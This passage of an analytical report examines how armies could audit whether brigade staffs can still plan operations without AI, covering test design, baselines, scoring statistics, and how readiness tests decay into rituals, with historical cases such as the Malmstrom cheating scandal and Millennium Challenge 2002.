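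Some conditions favoured the software less, since its developers had little time and both sides were new to the scenario. But the simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. Weather had caused problems in the previous sprint. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that some of the software's plans in that sprint were not completely viable, with subtle errors such as failing to choose the right sensor for the conditions. The Air Force's own account of that sprint said the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of one tool's recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Because a single correction could change the score that much, the score describes only one version of the tool on one set of problems.

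Speed is also hard to summarise in one figure. In the second sprint, the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the people produced three in 16 minutes. The software finished its set 120 times faster, offered about three times as many options, and produced them at 400 times the rate. An Air Force researcher quoted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* gave another figure for the same sprint, 30 times as many recommendations as people alone. She described the first sprint by the fall in decision time and the third by a 90 per cent gain in speed, although going from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95 per cent. Without the underlying times and counts, readers can't tell whether the tools or the people improved from one sprint to the next.

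Producing options was also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) dates the latest sprint to July 2026. That sprint moved towards problems that Ohlund said had "no perfect answer". Viability will be a weaker measure for those problems, because several options may be viable and the difficulty lies in choosing between them.

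### Three baselines

Examiners need a baseline to judge the options a staff makes without AI. This could be the performance of the same staff with AI or of staffs from before AI, or the time the enemy allows for planning.

Testing the same staff with and without AI shows how much it loses when the tools are gone. The July sprint used a design of this sort, with software measuring crews in baseline runs and in runs with the companies' tools added, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which gives no results. A staff that plans the river scenario with AI on Monday will remember the northern bridge when it plans the same scenario by hand on Tuesday. Each staff therefore needs a second scenario of similar difficulty, and about half the staffs should start without AI so that practice doesn't always favour the same condition.

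The gap between a staff's planning times with and without AI can also grow because the AI improves. The Pentagon wants to adopt new models quickly, so a staff could have a better tool at every exercise. If its unaided planning took 20 hours both last year and this year, while its planning with AI fell from 15 hours to 10, the gap would have doubled even though the officers were no worse at planning unaided. Examiners should therefore report the unaided time as well as the gap.

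Using different people for the two conditions creates further problems. At the Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students did a mission analysis by the usual method, while two others did one with AI agents they had built on a Palantir platform. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that the larger group took about five hours (the parts listed add up to five and a half) and the pair took two. The larger group therefore used at least 70 person-hours, and the pair used four. The pair spent one of their two hours setting up the agents, so a second analysis might have been even faster.

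The quality score in this trial was an "equivalence rating", on which 100 per cent meant an exact match with the human staff's work. The AI briefing scored 60 per cent overall and 90 per cent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. The human staff's work was both the competing product and the standard for scoring, so the AI could have lost points for finding an implied task that the 14 students had missed. The article judged the AI's problem and mission statements clearer than the students'. It attributed some of the AI's omissions, such as risk assessments, to gaps in the agents' instructions. It doesn't describe any blind grading, and one of its two authors was a student at the college.

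Neither group produced a course of action, so the trial can't show how well or how fast a staff develops options without AI. The 14 students also had "minimal" AI support, so even their mission analysis is not a strictly human-only baseline.

To judge whether planning skill has faded, testers could compare today's staffs with those from before AI, but the records may not exist. The CADET researchers had the matrices from five exercises and still could not say how many officers had made them or how long they took. Relying on memory instead may be unreliable. In that experiment, experienced officers gave real staff work an average of 4.4 on a scale where 5 meant typical practice. The five plans may have been below average, but the judges may also have remembered staff work as better than it was. Older staffs also differed from today's, with more people in some sections and fewer subjects to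 plan for. The Army was already complaining about its staffs' planning before generative AI, so a brigade could match its predecessors and still not plan well.

The time the enemy allows is a harder standard, and it should decide whether the staff passes. Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, the brigade at the river has 24 hours to plan. A staff that finishes in 22 hours passes even if it took twice as long as it would with AI, while one that finishes in 25 fails even if working without AI added only an hour. Comparisons with AI-assisted planning and with earlier staffs can then help explain why a staff was slow and show whether it is getting slower.

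### Counting options against a deadline

The following example is invented. Let N(T) be the number of distinct options that have passed all five screening tests by hour T. A brigade staff working with AI screens its options together and has three by hour 12, with none ready before then. On a comparable problem without AI, the same staff passes its first option at hour 9 and its second at hour 14. The counts at three possible deadlines are:

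| Deadline for the options | N(T) with AI | N(T) without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hour 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Hour 16 | 3 | 2 |

With a deadline of 8 hours, the staff fails with or without AI, so the examiners can't blame the failure on the loss of AI. At 12 hours, the staff without AI has one sound option, which leaves its commander no choice. At 16 hours it has two, one fewer than it would have with AI. If the standard is at least one sound option, the unaided staff passes at 12 and 16 hours. If the standard is two, it passes only at 16, and if it is three, it fails at every deadline. The examiners have to fix both the deadline and the required number of options before the exercise, or they could pick a combination afterwards that gives the verdict they want.

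At hour 10 the unaided staff would be ahead by one option to none, because it screened each option as soon as it was ready. If the AI-aided staff had done the same and passed an option at hour 6, the comparison at 8 hours would also have changed, and losing AI would have left the commander with no plan instead of one. Controllers should therefore record when each option passes, because the final total doesn't show this.

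The staff needs its options well before the order is due, because after screening them it still has to war-game and compare them, get a decision and write the order. If these steps take 12 hours at the river, a staff with 24 hours for planning needs its options by hour 12. If they take 16, it needs them by hour 8. Writing orders is one of the jobs for which the brigade at Fort Polk used software most. Without AI, the later steps would probably take longer, so the staff would need its options earlier while also producing them more slowly. A test that stops when the staff presents its options would miss any delay in the later steps.

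N(T) counts every passing option equally, but one excellent defence at hour 9 may be worth more than three mediocre ones at hour 12. Examiners could also report the judges' grade for the best option available at each deadline and note how much the options differ in concept. It is better to report these measures separately, because combining them into a single score would require deciding how many points of quality an hour is worth, which depends on the battle.

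### When judges disagree

Even the count in the example depends on who screens the options. Suppose the option that arrives at hour 14 also calls for fighting at the water's edge but places the reserve further north. One judge might consider this a new concept and count two options by hour 16, while another might consider it a variation and count only one. If the standard is two options, the staff would pass only with the first judge.

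Two judges' rate of agreement can overstate their consistency, because they would agree on some options by chance. Suppose two officers screen 20 options from several staffs. Each passes 12 and fails 8, and they give the same verdict on 14, or 70 per cent. If each had passed 60 per cent of the options at random, they would still have agreed on about 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38, so the officers achieved little more than a third of that maximum.

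Grades on a scale need more care because judges can disagree in different ways. If one judge gives three plans 7, 6 and 5 and another gives them 5, 4 and 3, the second is stricter but ranks the plans the same way. Subtracting each judge's average removes that difference. A third judge who gives them 5, 6 and 7 has the same average as the first but ranks the plans in reverse order, and no adjustment can remove that disagreement.

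Several judges have to grade the same plans to show whether their grades differ because some judges are stricter or because they disagree about the plans. In the CADET experiment, nine judges made at most 36 readings of 20 packages, fewer than two per package on average, although their comments showed significant differences of opinion about the same product. Random assignment of judges was a fair way to compare people with a program across all five scenarios, but it would be a weak way to grade one staff, whose result might depend on how strict its judge was. If judges' grades for the same plan had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of two judges would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the average of nine about 0.7. In the experiment, some of the scatter came from differences between the plans themselves. Examiners could also give a judge the same plan twice without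 telling him, in different formatting and some weeks apart, to check whether his grades are consistent.

Examiners should handle a disagreement between judges according to what it is about. If two judges differ over whether the reserve can reach the northern bridge in time, someone can drive the route. If they differ over whether the plan covers every task, they can check the division's order. If they differ over whether holding the river is worth a third of the reserve, more measurement won't settle it, because each is stating how much risk he would run. The brigade commander can say before the exercise what losses he would accept, and the judges can apply his limit. If he hasn't set one, the examiners should report both grades. If one colonel gives a plan 8 and another gives it 2 because of the losses, an average of 5 would make the plan look ordinary, though neither colonel thinks it is.

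## What turns an exercise into an audit

An exercise becomes an audit when people independent of the unit examine it against a standard fixed beforehand and record the result, and someone with authority can act on what they find. A division commander who wants to know whether a brigade can plan without AI needs an audit. If the brigade picked the day, chose the scenario and sent him only its best attempt, even careful grading won't tell him much.

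### Audits, training, experiments and inspections

Outside evaluators have less reason than the unit's own officers to overlook a failure. Setting the standard beforehand stops anyone from adjusting it to fit the result. The standard might be, for example, two sound options by hour 12. A written record keeps bad results from being lost. The consequences of failing can be mild, such as a retest or a week of refresher training, but if there are none, neither the staff nor the evaluators have much reason to take the test seriously.

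Training is meant to improve a staff, so a trainer who sees the staff miss an implied task can stop and explain it. Under the U.S. Marine Corps' *Evaluations and Assessments* (2023), leaders may halt a training exercise to correct a mistake, but they should let an evaluation continue unless the mistake endangers safety or the whole exercise. Army units retrain and retest any task they perform badly until they reach the standard, according to the U.S. Army's *FM 7-0, Training* (2021). This is a good way to learn, but an audit has to keep a record of the first attempt, because otherwise a staff that succeeded on the fourth attempt finishes with the same result as one that succeeded at once.

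One event can still both train a staff and audit it. *How to Evaluate Unit Performance*, an older Army guide, treats evaluations as part of training exercises. Combining the two works as long as the evaluators write down the score before anyone starts coaching.

An experiment compares ways of working. In a November wargame described by Small Wars Journal, two groups of 16 student officers using AI completed nine full turns in total in under three hours. Teams without AI completed no more than two turns in the same time. The wargame tested the method, and no working staff passed or failed.

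A paperwork inspection checks whether a test took place and whether the right people ran it. Semper Admin's *Admin Training Sustainment*, a guide for Marine administrators, describes inspectors who compare evaluators' appointment letters with training event entries and report any evaluator who lacked the qualification. This protects an audit from unqualified evaluators, but inspectors can do it without ever looking at a plan.

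### An afternoon without AI

Suppose the commander of the river brigade switches off his staff's AI at noon, sets a short planning problem, and is pleased with the staff's work at five o'clock. This exercise is not an audit, because he trained the officers he is judging, didn't say beforehand what he would consider a poor result, and kept no record, and because nothing would have happened if the staff had done badly.

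The exercise may still have been worth doing. It took half a day, he knows his officers better than any visitor could, and he may have found out that nobody had printed the fuel tables.

A brigade commander could make the exercise more rigorous by writing the pass mark on a whiteboard at noon, asking a colonel from another brigade to apply it, and filing the result. But he would still control who heard about the result. If his staff passes such tests half the time and he holds four, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. A division commander who saw only the best result could easily mistake an unreliable staff for a good one. The exercise becomes an audit once the division commander receives the result whether the staff passes or fails, and is prepared to act on it.

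Even then it might be a poor audit, because five hours is too short for a full planning cycle and software may have done the mission analysis that morning.

### Designing the test

A sound test starts with someone outside the brigade choosing both the staff and the date at random. If every brigade is in the draw, the results are evidence about the ones that were not picked, too. The brigade learns of the test that morning, so it loses whatever it had planned for the day. A compromise would be to announce only that a test will come in the next three months. Marine units get far more warning. Their formal evaluation cycle typically opens 18 to 24 months before deployment, according to Semper Admin.

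The examiners must also decide who counts as the staff. Harrell reports that the US Army authorises nine people for a division's plans cell and five for the cell that refines the next operation, while some divisions have more than 580 authorised posts. He urges divisions to organise their planners the same way all year, "not just when it is time" for a major exercise. An audit should therefore test the officers on duty that day, even if the staff has gaps, and bar the brigade from borrowing planners.

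Next, outsiders write a scenario that nobody in the brigade has seen. The officers may know the standard and even that they will have to plan a defence, but not which river it involves or where the bridges are. Writing a scenario takes skilled people's time, and reusing one saves money only until other staffs hear what is in it. The examiners also need someone to play the division headquarters and answer the staff's questions. Small Wars Journal describes a staff-college exercise in which a language model played that part, so that units could practise on their own schedule without occupying a real headquarters. In an audit, the controllers would have to check the model's replies, because a helpful answer about the division's intent could do part of the mission analysis for the staff.

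Technicians then remove the AI and everything it has left behind, including saved prompts, AI-drafted templates and last month's orders. Sorting old files by origin would be hopeless in a headquarters that has used AI for years, so they issue clean laptops with maps, doctrine and the unit's standing procedures. The report should mention that AI may have helped write those procedures. The officers hand over their phones and other private devices. The few people who have to keep their normal systems for the brigade's real business cannot take part.

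Observers log which documents and tools the officers use, whom they consult, and when each option is ready. Network records can confirm that no computer contacted an AI service. Without the observers' log, though, the examiners cannot rule out that someone consulted a chatbot away from the exercise. Planners may be tempted to cut the log to save money. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), written by a wargaming practitioner, reports that the data collection plan was often the first thing cut in wargaming.

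The plans are then put in a common format and mixed with plans from other staffs, and several judges grade them blind. Before a Marine evaluation, the senior evaluator has the others practise on a sample case and discuss their ratings until they all apply the scale the same way. The same practice would suit an audit and takes perhaps half a day.

The staff also plans a second, equally difficult problem with its AI on. This run helps the examiners explain a late plan but doesn't affect whether the staff passes. It roughly doubles the time the brigade spends on the audit.

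Finally, the evaluators send their report to the brigade commander and, at the same time, to a senior officer who was not responsible for training the staff. However, officers who know that the report will also go to someone more senior may be slower to admit what they can't do.

The following figures are invented. They assume 40 planners and count each 24-hour run as one day per planner.

| Step | Person-days |
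|---|---|
| Drawing the staff and the date | 1 |
| Writing two matched scenarios | 60 |
| Clearing files and devices | 4 |
| Planning without AI | 40 |
| Planning with AI | 40 |
| Observing and logging both runs | 12 |
| Editing and judging the plans | 10 |
| Writing the report | 3 |
| **Total** | **170** |

Dropping the run with AI would save 76 person-days, because it would also remove one scenario and half the observation. Using the same pair of scenarios for ten brigades would save 54 person-days per brigade, but the scenarios could leak. An army that is short of people should probably drop the run with AI first, because it would lose only part of the explanation for a failure, while a leaked scenario could make a pass worthless.

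### AI among the examiners

Assessing a large exercise takes far more people. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commands NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, said that the assessment after an exercise such as Steadfast Deterrence would take 200 to 250 people (Magnuson, 2026, *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation*). The 2025 exercise involved 4,800 people over nine days, or one assessor for every 19 to 24 participants. At that ratio, a staff of 40 would get about two assessors, too few to watch it round the clock and have several judges grade each plan. A brigade audit will therefore need more assessors per participant than a large exercise does.

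Von Butler thinks AI could cut the 250 assessors to 20 or 30, although he says assessment still requires human judgement. His superiors have also told him to reduce the number of people who prepare exercises. An army under similar pressure might well use AI to score a test of planning without AI.

Giving the options to software after the staff had finished them would not make them any less human-only. AI could reasonably transcribe discussions, sort the observers' notes by time and draft parts of the report. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) divides the work in wargames similarly. Software can draft rulings, but a person makes the final decision and separates real insights from accidents of the game.

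Using a model to grade the plans is riskier. It might favour plans like the ones it would write, and mark down a defence for being unusual even when that would surprise the enemy. If the same model had helped in the AI-assisted run, it would be grading its own work. Examiners could test for bias towards familiar plans by having officers and the model grade the same plans blind. The set would need to include some unusual but sound plans, because agreement on ordinary ones would not show whether the model grades unusual ones fairly.

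An army that let software do all its grading would lose the people who could tell when the software was wrong. The U.S. Marine Corps requires evaluators to be proficient in the tasks they evaluate. In an audit of planning without AI, the judges must therefore be able to plan without it themselves. Such judges will become harder to find as officers who learned to plan before AI reach retirement.

### From a score to a decision

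Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, argued that anyone who relies on a test score should set out each inference that leads from the score to a decision and give evidence for each one, because no test is valid or invalid in itself. Suppose the river brigade had to produce two sound options by hour 12 and did so by hour 11. The corps commander now wants to rely on the brigade to plan without AI in a war.

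He first has to accept that the score reflects what the staff did. The log must show that the AI was off, and the judges must agree closely enough that a different panel would have passed the same two options.

He must then infer that the staff would do as well on other days. That inference depends on testing the staff more than once, with different problems and different officers on shift. The evidence also goes out of date as people leave. Army commanders may already have to lower a unit's rating because of turnover after training, according to the U.S. Army's *MET Assessment Initiates the Training Management Cycle* (2026).

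The inference from exercises to war is weaker, because nobody in the test was under fire or had gone four nights without sleep. Controllers can add some strain by waking the staff at 3 a.m., removing the operations officer halfway through and moving the headquarters twice. An army could also check whether staffs that did well in audits later did better against the opposing force at a training centre. If they didn't, the audit would probably be measuring the wrong thing. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that audits predict performance in war, because the training centre fight is also an exercise.

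Failing an exercise is stronger evidence of how a staff would perform in war than passing one. A staff that can't plan by hand in a warm, safe building is unlikely to manage it in a trench, but passing doesn't rule out failure there.

Whether the evidence is strong enough also depends on the decision. A single failed test is enough reason to give a staff a week's practice, because little is lost if the staff didn't need it. Sending a brigade to war with no backup for its AI needs more evidence than a single pass. A pass by 40 planners also wouldn't justify cutting the staff to 20, because nobody tested a staff of 20.

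### Three passes in three

Suppose the brigade passes all three of its audits. Its true pass rate, the share it would pass over a great many such tests, could still be as low as 29 per cent. A staff with that rate would pass three in a row about 2.4 per cent of the time (0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29). A 95 per cent confidence interval conventionally leaves out 2.5 per cent at each end, so 29 per cent is its lower limit, to the nearest per cent. For n passes in n tests, the lower limit L is the number for which Lⁿ = 0.025.

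| Tests, all passed | Lowest pass rate inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 36 | 90% |

If a staff passes two tests out of three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from 9 to 99 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. A good staff that passes 90 per cent of the time still has a 27 per cent chance of failing at least one of three tests, so a commander who sacked his planners after a single failure would sometimes sack good ones.

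The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Three runs in one week, with the same officers and similar rivers, count as fewer than three independent tests. No brigade could take 36 tests either, since they would use 1,440 planner-days even without a second run. The brigade at Fort Polk produced three full orders in its whole rotation.

Testing many brigades once each is more practical. If ten brigades drawn at random all pass, the Army can be fairly confident that its brigades would pass at least 69 per cent of such tests overall, though it would know much less about any one brigade.

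Recording finishing times as well as passes and failures also helps. Suppose one staff finishes its orders at hours 18, 19 and 20 in three runs, and another at 21.5, 22.5 and 23.5, with a deadline of 24 hours. Both pass every run. If each staff's times follow a bell curve, a 95 per cent prediction interval for the next run is about 14 to 24 hours for the faster staff and 17.5 to 27.5 for the slower one. The slower staff could easily miss its next deadline, which a count of passes would not show. But three runs are too few to check the bell-curve assumption, and the times are of little use if the orders are bad.

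### Machinery that already exists

An army could build this partly on existing evaluation procedures. In a US Army external evaluation, the commander two levels above the unit directs and pays for the test. For a brigade, that would normally be the corps commander. Leaders from outside the unit conduct the test under a chief evaluator who holds at least the same rank as the unit's leader. Within ten working days of the exercise, the chief evaluator sends the unit's commander and the next commander up a report on whether the unit met its training objectives, with a copy to the senior commander.

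The standards are public. Evaluators follow an outline of each task and mark each step "GO" or "NO GO", according to the U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet*. Trainers use the same outlines to find out what a unit needs to practise (the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes fourth TC in series*). The outlines are fine for a step such as issuing a warning order, but a war game is harder to mark this way, because officers can complete every step and learn nothing about their plan.

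The evaluators come from outside the unit, but they are sometimes close to it. In one of the manual's examples, the leader of a company's third platoon evaluates its second. The next higher commander also agrees the objectives beforehand, and the unit's commander concentrates his training on them. Above all, "only commanders assess training", so the unit's commander uses the evaluators' findings to make his own rating of the unit as trained, practised or untrained. He may have good reasons to disagree with them, but for an audit their verdict should go up the chain of command unaltered, alongside his.

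The manual already tells units to make training gradually harder by adding conditions such as degraded communications and the loss of key leaders. Adding the loss of AI to those conditions would be a small change on paper. External evaluations are probably the best place for the Army to start.

Outside observers watch division staffs during Warfighter Exercises, which are large simulated campaigns. Harrell's account of divisions that skip their war games is based on what these observers saw. The observers also coach the staffs, and he doesn't describe them passing or failing anyone. But they have watched enough divisions to know what ordinary planning looks like, which would make them useful judges.

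At the National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert, the resident opposing force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, jams visiting brigades' radios in the middle of a battle and has tried fake orders in AI-generated copies of their commanders' voices. Officers from the regiment described the effects in Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’*. Army units plan four layers of communication, from primary to emergency, and the regiment cannot cut them all. But a visiting staff that drops from a live digital map to crackling radio decides more slowly, and its units then attack piecemeal. The officers blame this partly on over-reliance on technology. They are describing opponents they often beat, and the article gives no figures.

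The regiment has the same digital systems as the rest of the Army. Its commander, Colonel Kevin Black, said that it constantly sends information over all four layers, so losing one "doesn't slow us down". Leaders at the front decide for themselves when to switch. Planning staffs could try something similar by having one section keep its running estimate on paper every week, whether or not the network is up. But the regiment gets an unusual amount of practice, so it would be unfair to hold a visiting brigade to its standard. Captain Jake Thomas, the head of its information warfare section, has fought eight to ten simulated battles a year for seven years.

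A rotation at the training centre is a harsher test than a classroom planning exercise, but it isn't an audit of planning without AI. The enemy attacks whatever it can reach, so two brigades may lose different tools at different times. A poor result could come from bad driving as easily as from a bad plan. The centre would be a good place to check whether audit scores predict how brigades perform there.

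Outside the Army, NATO's tactical evaluations send teams from other commands to judge a unit against alliance standards. Airline pilots fly regular checks with an examiner, usually in a simulator, and those who fail may not carry passengers until they retrain and pass. Check flights have the clearest consequences of these systems, but they are easier to run because an examiner can give every crew the same engine failure and largely knows the right response.

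No armed force appears to have published a requirement that its staffs pass a planning test without AI. One could exist in an internal order, and individual commanders may hold such tests on their own authority. The three captains who planned with AI at Fort Polk recommend rehearsing without it, but only as advice. In their Modern War Institute article, they also expect the Army's planning manual to need a chapter on AI-enabled staff work, which would be an obvious place for such a requirement.

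Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* quotes a call for AI-based wargames to become the default in every planning exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College from the 2026–27 academic year. If the college agreed, it would have to keep some teams planning without AI so that it could still compare aided and unaided performance.

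## How tests of readiness become rituals

A test of readiness becomes a ritual when people still carry it out and report it as if it showed capacity, but its result no longer depends on capacity. An army could test its staffs' planning without AI every year for a decade and build a long record of passes that is poor evidence of how they plan. No armed force appears to have published enough results from such a test to show this happening, so the evidence comes from other military tests and from studies of auditing and disaster planning.

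### When a pass stops being evidence

Suppose half of an army's brigade staffs can plan without AI and half can't. What a commander learns when a staff passes the test depends on how often each half passes. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Capable staffs that pass | Other staffs that pass | Chance that a staff that passed is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Softened | 95% | 80% | 54% |
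| Ritual | 95% | 95% | 50% |

Before any test, the commander would have given each staff a 50 per cent chance of being capable. A pass in the demanding test raises that to 82 per cent, while a pass in the ritual leaves it at 50. A demanding test can gradually become a ritual over several years without anyone cheating or deciding to weaken it. The staffs may all still plan well, but their passes are not evidence of this because they would have passed even if they planned badly.

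Practising for a test makes it a ritual when officers learn the answer rather than the skill being tested. Suppose a brigade will be audited on planning a river defence by hand. If it spends the month before the audit planning such defences, its result improves because its officers have become better planners. If it spends the month memorising last year's winning plan, its result improves but its officers' ability hardly changes. An examiner can tell which happened by moving the problem to another river. Officers who practised planning will still do well, while those who memorised the plan will position the reserve as if the bridge were in the same place as last year.

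### Checks that reassure

From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, traced this growth to political demands for accountability. Auditors often can't judge a doctor's or a teacher's work directly, so they check the organisation's own records and controls, and their approval reassures outsiders.

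Suppose a division commander has assured his corps that every brigade can plan without AI, and the corps has passed this on. A failed test would now embarrass several headquarters, so the test can become easier without anyone ordering it. The division fixes the date months ahead to avoid clashes, someone picks a scenario that went smoothly last time, and an evaluator writes "needs improvement" where he might have written "fail". An inspector later confirms that every brigade held its test and filed the form. After a few years the army has no recorded failures, and each office can cite the others' paperwork as evidence of readiness.

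*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) describes a later model in which the audit trail, the record an auditor uses to follow what people did, also shapes the organisation. A staff that must log each step of its planning might hold a ten-minute war game just to fill in the log entry for one.

### Plans for disasters that nobody can control

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studies plans for nuclear accidents, huge oil spills and nuclear war. He calls many of them "fantasy documents" because they had no chance of working but served as symbols of control. Guillén's (2001) review of the book retells the case of the US Postal Service, whose plan for nuclear war covered lines of command and transport. When a congressional committee examined the plan in the early 1980s, members asked who would be left to write or read letters.

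Organisations write such plans partly because they treat a rare disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. Electricity companies often repair lines after storms, and Clarke found that they used their storm plans as blueprints for nuclear accidents. A brigade staff that has coped with several two-hour network failures could likewise write a plan for losing AI that amounts to waiting, phoning the division and using yesterday's drafts. None of this would help in the second week of an outage. In an exercise, the staff could also take a stored plan, change the place names and present it on time.

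Guillén complains that Clarke wavers between saying that fantasy documents change nothing and saying that they add to the danger by making people less vigilant. Guillén suspects the second is right. It easily could be in a headquarters, because a commander who trusts a written plan for working without AI has less reason to make practical preparations, such as printing maps.

Documents written after a failure can have the same fault. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that organisations often produce "lessons learned" papers to prove that someone in authority has acted, and that it is hard to test whether the organisations learned anything.

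### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor. The British economist Charles Goodhart made a related argument about monetary policy, that a long-standing statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control.

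Suppose staffs that produce two sound options early have generally been good staffs. If the army starts promoting commanders whose staffs finish early, commanders will look for any way to finish early. One borrows the division's two best planners for the week, and another cuts the argument over the map that would have improved his options. Finishing early then becomes much weaker evidence of a good staff.

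The US Air Force had a problem like this with the officers who stand ready to launch its nuclear missiles. They took a monthly knowledge test with a pass mark of 90 per cent (Raatz, 2014, *Air Force Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force*). Investigators looking into drug use found illicit test material on airmen's phones, and in January 2014 the service announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating (Lowther, 2015, *A year later*). Lowther was one of seven people who then investigated. Four officers known as "librarians" at the centre of the exchange texted answers (PBS, *Four librarians core nuclear cheating ring*).

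In the end, 100 officers were implicated, though nine of the allegations were unsubstantiated (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*). The investigators found that senior commanders had demanded perfect scores and tacitly condoned some of the rule-breaking. The Air Force removed nine mid-level commanders and let the colonel in charge of the wing resign, but punished nobody above him (Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*). The habit probably began before those commanders arrived. The investigators found that instructors at the initial training base had "conditioned" students to "expect help on tests", according to the Observer-Reporter.

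Yet most missile officers could apparently pass without help. The head of US Strategic Command ordered the whole force to retake the test, and 95.6 per cent of the 472 officers who did so passed, which a spokeswoman said was in line with past averages (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*). These officers had a strong reason to study, and most had never been accused of cheating. Still, the result suggests that the pressure for perfect scores did more harm than the pass mark. An officer who would have scored 93 without help met the Air Force's standard for competence but had a reason to cheat, and commanders could no longer tell from a score of 100 who knew the material best.

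Ranking brigades by how fast they plan without AI would invite the same behaviour. Examiners should still record finishing times, but promotions should not depend on improving them.

### Reports that nobody believes

Officers also report false results because they don't have time to do the work they are reporting on. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 count in which the US Army required 297 days of training from company commanders who had 256 days available. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete everything required of them before a deployment. Officers could seldom admit this, so they decided for themselves which tasks to do and which to only report as done.

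Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers at the Army War College, talked with scores of officers about what happened next. One captain described squads in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times, once for each member. Another had reported for months that 90 per cent of his vehicles were ready, knowing they would all break down if anyone ordered him to move. A third had to send headquarters an illustrated summary of every incident on his deployment, and began pasting in old summaries when a similar incident occurred. A staff with a stored plan for the river could save time the same way.

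The people who received the reports often knew they were unreliable. An officer on the Army staff in the Pentagon said, "Nobody believes the data." Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception". Wong and Gerras also heard about American units that rated the readiness of the foreign forces they worked with. The ratings tended to fall when a new American unit arrived and rise when it was about to leave, which made each unit appear to have improved the forces it worked with.

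Wong and Gerras did not choose their officers at random or count false reports, so readers cannot tell from their work how common false reporting is. False reporting also had limits. One officer said people reported enemy contact and casualties promptly and accurately because they understood what the reports were for. Others admitted to being careless with requirements they thought were pointless.

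Their main remedies are to talk openly about the problem, cut the number of requirements, and accept an honest 85 per cent where the Army now expects 100. They would also check minor matters by sampling or auditing instead of asking for an officer's signature. This is a strong argument against making every brigade certify each year that it can plan without AI, because some would have no time for the test and would sign anyway. The army would get better evidence by choosing a few brigades at random and testing them properly.

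### An inspection that units prepared for

The trouble with US Air Force inspections was how much wings prepared for them. A major command would send its inspector general and dozens of specialist teams to assess a wing's readiness, and the wing would spend months preparing. Moody Air Force Base's *New system aligns mission, inspection readiness* quotes a major who called this a "hyper ramp-up". Another officer said the inspections judged units "in a way we don't do business every day" (Labadens, in *Unit effectiveness inspection*). The preparation may have improved the wings for a while, but it meant that inspectors saw them at their best.

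In 2013 the Air Force began to replace these visits with continuous evaluation of each wing over two years (Caya, *Air Force changes inspection process*). The wing commander runs most of the inspections, and the major command makes a final visit. The director of inspections told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the higher commander now tells the wing commander to inspect his own unit and report how ready it is (*Inspection Process Revamped*).

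A wing has less reason to put on a show under this system, but its commander is now the main judge of his own work and has much the same reasons to report good news as the officers who spoke to Wong and Gerras. It is hard to say whether the change made the results more honest, since nobody seems to have published a comparison of announced and unannounced inspections.

Early in 2026 the Air Force reinstated "no-notice" combat readiness inspections, in which a large team of inspectors arrives suddenly, according to Lieutenant General Scott Pleus. Task & Purpose's *Air Force to bring back ‘no-notice’ combat readiness inspections* (2026) includes a photograph of airmen in Nebraska being briefed for an upcoming inspection, so at least one wing knew about its inspection in advance. Pleus also said that a failure would be "a commander's fault". Surprise makes it harder for units to prepare a performance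 for inspectors, but blaming commanders for failures gives them a stronger motive to find out the date.

### The fleet that came back

Controllers can also turn a test into a ritual while it is running. In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, an exercise with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, to assess a new way of fighting called rapid decisive operations. A US force, Blue, faced an opponent, Red, in the Persian Gulf. In a secret account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Red's commander described how the controllers had limited him. The Pentagon declassified parts of the account in 2024.

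Red attacked the Blue fleet with ships, aircraft and missiles. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the damage and concluded that Blue's losses included major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Red's commander writes that the controllers had "re-engineered" the number to leave Blue with just enough ships to continue.

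From 29 July the exercise director gave instructions directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Red's commander. One message described having Red switch on its air defence radars so that Blue could strike them, and then switch off any that survived. On 5 August, when Blue couldn't gather enough force for its planned attack on four islands, the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of them. The controllers' rule for the night shift also allowed only Blue to start a fight.

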